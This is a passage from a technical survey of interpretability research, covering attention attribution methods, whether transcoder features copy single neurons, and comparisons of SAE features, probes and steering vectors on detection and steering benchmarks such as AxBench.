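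Longer plans were much harder to find. Given 985 opening lines of verse, the 14B model wrote a second line that rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of planning. But they did not seem to choose the earlier words in the line to set up the new rhyme. When a model was given its original second line without the last word, and the new rhyme was still boosted, it was just as likely to produce that rhyme as it was after the line it had written under steering.

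This differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the difference may partly reflect the tools. The automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and the strengths came from a manual search. Some circuits in the 14B model did contain features that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", so planning a few words ahead may be starting to appear at this size.

### The part that attention plays

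The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what a head copied from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. Sometimes that is the main thing we want to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the word to the earlier "Sally", which is obvious from the prompt, but doesn't show how the model located it. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model determined that B was right.

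Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the patterns with pairs of features. A head's score for looking from token $q$ to token $k$ depends on the activations at both. If SAE features rebuild each activation, the score becomes a sum over pairs, plus terms for biases and errors:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

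Here $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing tokens. Each term is how much feature $i$ on the attending token and feature $j$ on the other token together raise or lower the attention score.

In the Sally example, an important feature on "Sally" represented the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed it from the scores of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice.

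This method uses SAEs on the residual stream, so it loses the fixed weights that transcoders provide across MLP layers. Kamath and colleagues chose it because transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. If each layer has 32 heads and the residual stream counts as one more route, there are $33^3$, or about 36,000, routes across three layers, not counting the different tokens a route can pass through. The method also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention pattern depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare.

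Another option is to replace the attention layers too. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute called Lorsa, which learns to predict an attention layer's output from its input. It has thousands of small attention units, and each one reads a single direction $w_v$ and writes a single direction $w_o$. The activation of a unit at token $t$ is

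$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is how much the unit attends to token $s$. Only the units with the largest activations at each token write to the output. A unit is therefore much like a transcoder feature that can read from several tokens.

The method uses so many units because each original head may perform several functions in superposition, just as a neuron may represent several concepts. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active per token. In a smaller model, about a quarter of the units corresponded to functions that the original model spread over several heads.

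Some of the units are easy to interpret. On the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama carried the first number to the final token. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In 24 comparisons with SAEs of the same size, the units had higher label scores in six, lower scores in three, and about the same scores in the other 15.

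The units' attention patterns are still complicated. He and colleagues could limit each unit to reading one direction and writing one direction, but performance suffered when they simplified the part that computes its attention pattern. So they kept that part as large as in an original head and had groups of units share it. Training can also leave many units unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) greatly reduced this problem by initializing the units in the directions that the original heads use most.

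OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt. The graphs have nodes for attention units as well as transcoder features, and selecting a unit lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another. This approach keeps the fixed weights of transcoders and shows much of what was missing when attention patterns were frozen. It is probably less accurate, because errors now enter at the attention layers too. When Kamath and colleagues tried their own attention replacement, the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

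## Whether transcoder features are the model's own neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons in the layer that the transcoder imitates. The paper challenges the generally held view that neurons are too polysemantic to use in attribution graphs, which is why researchers build the graphs from learned features.

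### Treating a neuron as a feature

The models they studied have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron compares the activation $x$ with two templates instead of one:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. A neuron therefore usually fires strongly only if the first dot product is positive, and the second dot product determines the sign of its activation.

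If the two templates are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the input $(3, 3)$ gives a value of about 9, and $(3, -3)$ gives about $-9$. The input $(4.2, 0)$ is about as long as the other two but gives zero. The neuron responds most strongly along the sum of its templates, $(1, 1)$, where it adds its output vector to the residual stream, and along their difference, $(1, -1)$, where it subtracts that vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, each with its own encoder direction.

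Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers keep only the $k$ strongest on each token, usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. The layer then works like a small transcoder that needs no training.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature here if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a separate cluster.

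A matching decoder is not enough to show that a feature is one of the model's own neurons. For features whose decoders matched a neuron, the researchers tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random example where the feature fires than on a random one where it doesn't, with 0.5 being chance. The median AUC was about 0.998 for features whose encoders also had a similarity of at least 0.85 to the neuron's, but about 0.61 for those with a similarity of 0.3 to 0.5.

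### How common neuron features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. At the 0.7 threshold, neuron features accounted for 14% to 59% of feature activations in the second half of the layers, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. At the looser threshold of 0.6, they accounted for 38% to 83% of feature activations two-thirds of the way through each model.

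In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, neuron features made up only 7% of the features in the second half of the model but 53% of the activations, because they fire far more often than other features. But a neuron feature typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so it seems to fire in only some of the contexts where the neuron is active.

The pattern is weaker in early layers. In the same transcoder, neuron features accounted for 22% of activations in the first half of the model. In attribution graphs, they made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, but about 40% or more in the last third. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that neurons in early layers are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

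### Whether the other features are real

A feature that matches no single neuron could still represent a real combination of several. The researchers tested this in three ways, and the results depend partly on how the transcoder was trained.

They first trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, with each pair differing only in its random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half of these were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons when each sign is counted separately. The larger transcoders had about 50 times that many features, but the number that recurred was only slightly higher than the number of neurons.

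JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but only about 13,000 features in the dictionary were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not explained these features, but they write in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. That claim is too strong for JumpReLU transcoders. The difference matters because Gemma Scope 2 and many other public transcoders use JumpReLU.

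The second test was whether a transcoder responds to small input changes the way the layer does. The layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian has one term for each active feature, so the researchers could compute it for neuron features alone. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's. Neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features scored about 0.05. Across late layers, the pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

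The layer's own Jacobian is a sum over its neurons, so features that copy neurons have an advantage in matching it. But features that captured real combinations of neurons should have matched part of it too. The other features' failure to do so is stronger evidence against them than the stability test, since it holds for JumpReLU transcoders. The Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes to the layer's input, so these features might still predict the effects of larger ones.

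The third test compared features with their random starting points. In TopK transcoders, the encoders of neuron features had almost no similarity left to their initial directions, while those of the other features had a median similarity of 0.48. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most live features of both kinds had moved far from their starting points.

This suggests starting each encoder at a neuron's direction before training. On the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of features then had encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, up from 11%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead features. However, the higher share is weak evidence that transcoder features are the model's own neurons, because TopK features tend to stay near where they start.

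### Neurons against transcoders

If transcoders mostly copy neurons, researchers might do just as well with the neurons themselves. The answer depends on what they want to measure.

| Test | Pruned neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the model's predictions | Better, after a trained correction | Worse |
| Rebuilding the layer's output | Worse | Better |
| Detecting 113 varied properties with one unit | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
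| Telling units apart by their strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Telling units apart across all activation strengths | Worse | Better |
| Finding a unit for a two-word phrase | Almost never | Up to 75.6% of phrases |

The first row uses KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $P$ is the original model's prediction for the next token and $Q$ is the replacement model's, then

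$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum covers every possible token $t$. If the original gives "Austin" 80% and "Dallas" 20%, a replacement that gives each 50% has a KL divergence of about 0.19. A perfect match has zero.

Without any correction, pruned neurons did badly on KL and reconstruction, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map, $\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$, on the pruned output $y$. This brought the KL below that of transcoders on several models, but the reconstruction error was still higher. Adding a skip path and other terms reduced the error further but did not improve the KL. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

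That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison gives neurons an advantage. The researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL itself, and gave the transcoders no such correction. A similar correction might reduce a transcoder's KL too.

The result also doesn't carry over to attribution graphs. At 10 to 100 active features per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, although the TopK transcoders did not. Neuron graphs can still be useful, and the researchers used one to find neurons related to distress.

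The third row comes from sparse probing, which finds the single feature or neuron that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as positive sentiment. Across nine comparisons, the average AUC was 0.03 to 0.07 higher for neurons than for features. Neurons also did better when probes used up to 16 units.

The test on two-word phrases casts doubt on what these scores mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 phrases, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for a unit that distinguished each phrase from texts containing only one of its words. The neurons they chose had an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that most activated each neuron almost never contained the phrase, so a neuron can help detect a phrase in a test without representing it.

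For a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, the text that most activated the chosen feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. This shows that a transcoder can find specific concepts that no single neuron represents, but not all transcoders do it well. The figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder on Qwen 3 4B and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, though the two had similar AUCs.

The fourth and fifth rows come from a test in which a judge model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to match another passage to one of them. When the passages came only from the strongest activations, the judge did about equally well with neurons and transcoder features. When they covered the full range of strengths, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons. The weaker activations of neurons appear to form several clusters with different meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues,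 2026) still treats polysemantic neurons as widespread and uses several AI agents to interpret them.

### Arithmetic and the word "red"

Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy to 30.6%.

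Of these features, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 did not. Removing only the 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%, while removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers consider the 24 artifacts of training. But removing both groups did much more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may well matter in combination with the others.

Another example favours the transcoder more clearly. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons fire in one of its late layers. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time and has features specifically for red. The researchers see this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can sometimes resolve real polysemanticity.

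### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued more broadly, in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons in large models have one main job and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The claim attracted attention partly because Cammarata had co-written some of the work that made polysemantic neurons well known.

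One of the best-known examples is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks they share a pointed V shape. The neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, researchers can often understand a neuron by finding how its meanings are connected, without first separating them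 with a dictionary.

The main evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

GPT-2 XL, an older model, allows a more direct comparison with earlier results. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. Better tools probably explain some of the increase, but a looser standard for "one meaning" could also contribute.

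Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. For example, someone given only the label "iy" would not predict that the neuron responds to "do it yourself", though its history may explain why it does.

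People can also easily find a pattern after looking at examples, even for random directions, as in the test that Shi and colleagues cite. The 90% estimate would be more convincing if the same audit rated random directions much lower, or if people could use the audit's descriptions to predict where each neuron fires on new text.

The opposite mistake is possible too. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may use concepts that researchers don't recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see no pattern in the texts that activate a direction for entropy.

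People might not understand the model even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Nanda points out that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because its role may depend on which other neurons fire with it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper had not yet been published when the essay appeared.

### What dictionaries would still be needed for

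Shabalin and Piotrowski's findings support a narrower claim than Cammarata's. They found that strong activations in later layers are often easy to interpret, but that weak activations mix several meanings. For those layers, neurons are at least a serious baseline. They recommend comparing any new dictionary with about 64 neurons per token, split by sign, and looking most closely at features that recur across training runs and match the layer's behaviour.

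They also advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. This would rule out most transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which divide an MLP layer into many smaller ones and use only a few on each token. One such Qwen model has 131,584 neurons in a layer, while a typical transcoder has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron. When the researchers trained a transcoder on this model from ordinary starting weights, its features matched only about a quarter of the neurons, so it was an incomplete copy of the neurons already available.

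If Cammarata's stronger claim also holds, transcoders and SAEs on MLP layers lose much of their original purpose. Neurons need no training and don't change between runs, and keeping all of them leaves no reconstruction error. Transcoders could still be useful for early layers, specific phrases and combinations such as "red". Neurons would also be an alternative to SAEs trained on MLP outputs. In the one pair that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, neuron features also made up most of the recurring features.

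SAEs on the residual stream are much less affected, because there are no neurons there to use instead. Superposition could also occur there even if every neuron had only one meaning. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, so about 348,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions. Their output vectors must overlap, and a researcher who sees only the sum still has to work out which neurons contributed. Steering vectors are also largely unaffected, since they do not depend on what individual neurons mean.

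Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable. Balsam favours methods that find groups of related directions, rather than single directions, for the residual stream, and a separate method for attention.

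## Detection and steering compared on the same tasks

People usually use a direction either to detect whether a text expresses a concept or to make the model express it. Steering vectors, SAE features and transcoder features can all do both, but most direct comparisons leave out transcoder features.

### Detecting concepts with poor data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. In the main experiments, each classifier, or probe, took one activation per text as input, from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

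An ordinary linear probe can use every coordinate of that activation. For the SAE probes, the researchers encoded the activation with a Gemma Scope SAE and picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. They then fitted a logistic regression using only those features. They expected this to help most when data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

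They therefore made the data worse by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, flipping up to half of the labels, or testing the probes on texts unlike the training texts, such as texts in another language.

The researchers imagined two practitioners who train several probes for each task and keep the one that does best on validation data. The first has five ordinary kinds of probe, and the second also has SAE probes. Choosing probes this way avoids trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result, which could have made SAEs look good by luck. With up to 1,024 training examples, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data for up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still didn't improve.

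Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the training texts, so for those two conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe gave no advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar texts. In one task, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance), but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it was detecting an English expression, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", was broader.

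An earlier Anthropic study, *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (2024), had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It took each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a text, and did the same with each coordinate of the activation for the ordinary probe. That is a weak baseline, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one, which learns both where to look and what to look for:

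$$\text{score} = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(h_t \cdot q)\,(h_t \cdot v)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation of token $t$, the learned vector $q$ sets how much each token counts, and the learned vector $v$ detects the concept. SAE probes that used all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks. When both the SAE and ordinary methods included a choice between last-token and all-token probes, the figure fell to 8.7%.

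Newer SAE designs may not be much better for probing than older ones. Across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a task closer to practical use, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

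The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar kinds. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of this gap.

Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A dictionary can therefore look adequate for a task when it is tested only on familiar prompts.

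SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probes too, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with an SAE and then checked whether they had needed one. One SAE feature that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished human from AI text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They found the same clue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it fired most. Both methods also pointed to labelling errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three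 language models later voted on the labels, the result differed from the original label for 25% of the sentences. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the corrected labels much better than logistic regression did, presumably because logistic regression had been trained on the wrong ones.

Smith and colleagues' results contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to put less effort into basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs are useful for exploring data and debugging strange behaviour but are unlikely to transform interpretability, and they had the same doubt about transcoders.

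Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because a concept like "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts. Marks thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. A fairer test would let a person read the feature labels and discard features that look irrelevant.

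Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to judge the relevance of eight features per task. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were far smaller than the drop in the SAE probes' AUC between familiar and unfamiliar texts.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that the pessimism was based on many results, not only probing. But he also thought the size of the gap counts against SAEs, because a dictionary with the right concepts should have come close. Marks's objection does limit what the probing results can show about whether SAEs find a model's concepts. It doesn't matter to someone who has labelled examples and only needs a classifier, because a linear probe takes less compute and usually works better.

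### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests detection and steering on the same concepts. It covers two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are the labels of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, so every concept has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it.

For each concept, the supervised methods get 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions in a way that brings in the concept. The negative examples are the Gemma model's replies to other instructions. The detection test adds harder negative examples that use a related word in a different sense.

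To test steering, the researchers have the model follow ten instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent text ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{C} + \tfrac{1}{I} + \tfrac{1}{F}}$$

A zero for concept, instruction or fluency makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, give examples. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user to drink responsibly. The reply scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a feature for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 2 for concept but 0 overall.

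The table gives the averages over the two layers of each model for steering, and over all four layers for detection.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Finetuning, LoReFT | not tested | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Finetuning, all weights | not tested | 0.68 | not tested |
| Finetuning, LoRA | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
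| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains a vector.

Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model, which presumably follows instructions better. ReFT-r1 was the only steering vector that came near finetuning. The difference in means beat the SAE features on average, but both steered poorly, and the difference in means won on only about 60% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

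The detection results suggest that many labels were wrong or too vague. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The supervised methods' scores are less impressive given that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Different models had written the positive and negative training examples, so a probe could also have learned differences between the models' writing styles.

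A vector that detects a concept well may not steer well. The linear probe matched the difference in means at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well. Using the training data to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the 144 training examples for a supervised vector cost less than one cent per concept, so cost is not much of an obstacle. They used the same approach to build dictionaries of about 16,000 supervised vectors. This reduces the SAE's advantage in scale, but the SAE can still find concepts that nobody has named.

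### A reply with better-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had underrated SAEs by relying on poor labels. They replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users mark their posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B and recorded how often each SAE feature fired in each post. If a feature fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, they treated that as a prediction that the post had the tag. They scored each pair of feature and tag by

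$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the correct predictions, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is then about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that fire mainly on posts with the tag, even if they miss some.

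They then dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. For several forums, the average steering score was about as high as LoRA's in AxBench. Prompting scored higher, but the features nearly matched it on the concept score alone. Most of the difference therefore arose because steering made the output less fluent or made the model follow the instruction less well.

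The two papers give different accounts of how AxBench set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, and present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each method and concept. If so, both papers tuned the strength for each feature, though by different procedures. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the strength and five to score it, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and averaged over many ways of splitting the instructions.

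These details probably don't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were close to those in AxBench. They steered by clamping the feature instead of adding its direction, which probably didn't help, because clamping did worse than adding in Wu and colleagues' tests (0.088 compared with 0.165 on average).

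The choice of features and concepts matters more. AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list of labels, while the reply kept only the best matches between features and popular topics. Even with their old Neuronpedia labels, the selected features steered better than random ones, so the gain came partly from the features themselves. The new concepts also seem easier, because prompting scored higher on them too.

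The comparison with LoRA is unreliable because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench and did not train it on the new concepts, where it might also have done better. They did not rerun the difference in means or ReFT-r1 either. Their results show that some SAE features steer far better than the average in AxBench suggests, but not that SAEs steer as well as finetuning or better than a simple steering vector. The same approach also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

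Jørgensen and Hansen object to the comparison with prompting, because developers train models to follow prompts, and they describe steering with features as "controlled damage". They think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label is right. They also found replies that the judge seemed to score wrongly. In one, Gemma wrote a code example with a comment in Spanish when a feature for Spain was turned up, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

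### Whether readable features steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the common assumption that a feature with a clear meaning will also steer well. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well labels predicted where its features fire, and how well 100 of its features steered under AxBench's scoring.

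Kendall's rank coefficient measures how consistently SAEs with better labels also steer better. It is the share of SAE pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across all pairs it was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, the coefficient was 0.54. Among those with 520 or 820 it was slightly negative, although these figures are rough because there were only 15 SAEs at each level. The coefficient also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a particular feature with a good label will steer well.

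Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to pick features. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, their confidence measure is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most likely tokens. A feature that barely changes $C_k$ has little effect on what the model writes next, so the researchers favoured features that changed it most in either direction. They compared this with the output score, an earlier measure of a feature's effect on the output that Jørgensen and Hansen also used. The table shows the average steering scores.

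| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by their effect on the output therefore at least roughly doubled the score in every case. The advantage of the new measure over the old one is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52%, but the scores in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also grouped the features by the new measure, tested how well each group steered, and kept the best group for each SAE, which may have inflated the result.

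Selection raises the average partly by leaving out concepts whose features don't work. This helps a researcher who wants a set of features that steer, but someone who needs a particular concept may find its feature was left out.

The paper also claims that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected features. Its evidence is a coefficient of $-0.069$ between an SAE's label scores and its percentage *gain* from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less to gain, so this coefficient is weak evidence of whether the selected features with better labels steer better.

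When several features are used to steer one concept, the best individual features may not make the best set. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank features by how differently they behave on two contrasting sets of texts, then steer with a hundred or more of the top-ranked features together. Performance did not keep improving as they added features. When they kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. Because they tried 32 random sets per test, a few of these improvements could be due to chance.

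They attribute this to feature splitting, since the ranking may pick some of a concept's split features and miss others. They therefore added features whose directions were close to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less similar features less weight. This usually improved the success rate by a point or two.

The study also compared these methods with an ordinary difference in means on three tasks: changing the sentiment of a text, making it less toxic, and settling conflicts between different sources of knowledge. Even without the added features, all four SAE methods beat the difference in means on every task with Llama 2 7B, and on two of the three with Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, the best of the four succeeded on 50.0% of the sentiment tests and the difference in means on 42.5%.

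AxBench, which seems to contradict this result, used one SAE feature per concept. Liu and colleagues combined many features, using contrasting examples to choose and weight them, so their methods are closer to a filtered difference in means. Like steering vectors, these methods also need examples of the concept.

### Features that look alike but steer differently

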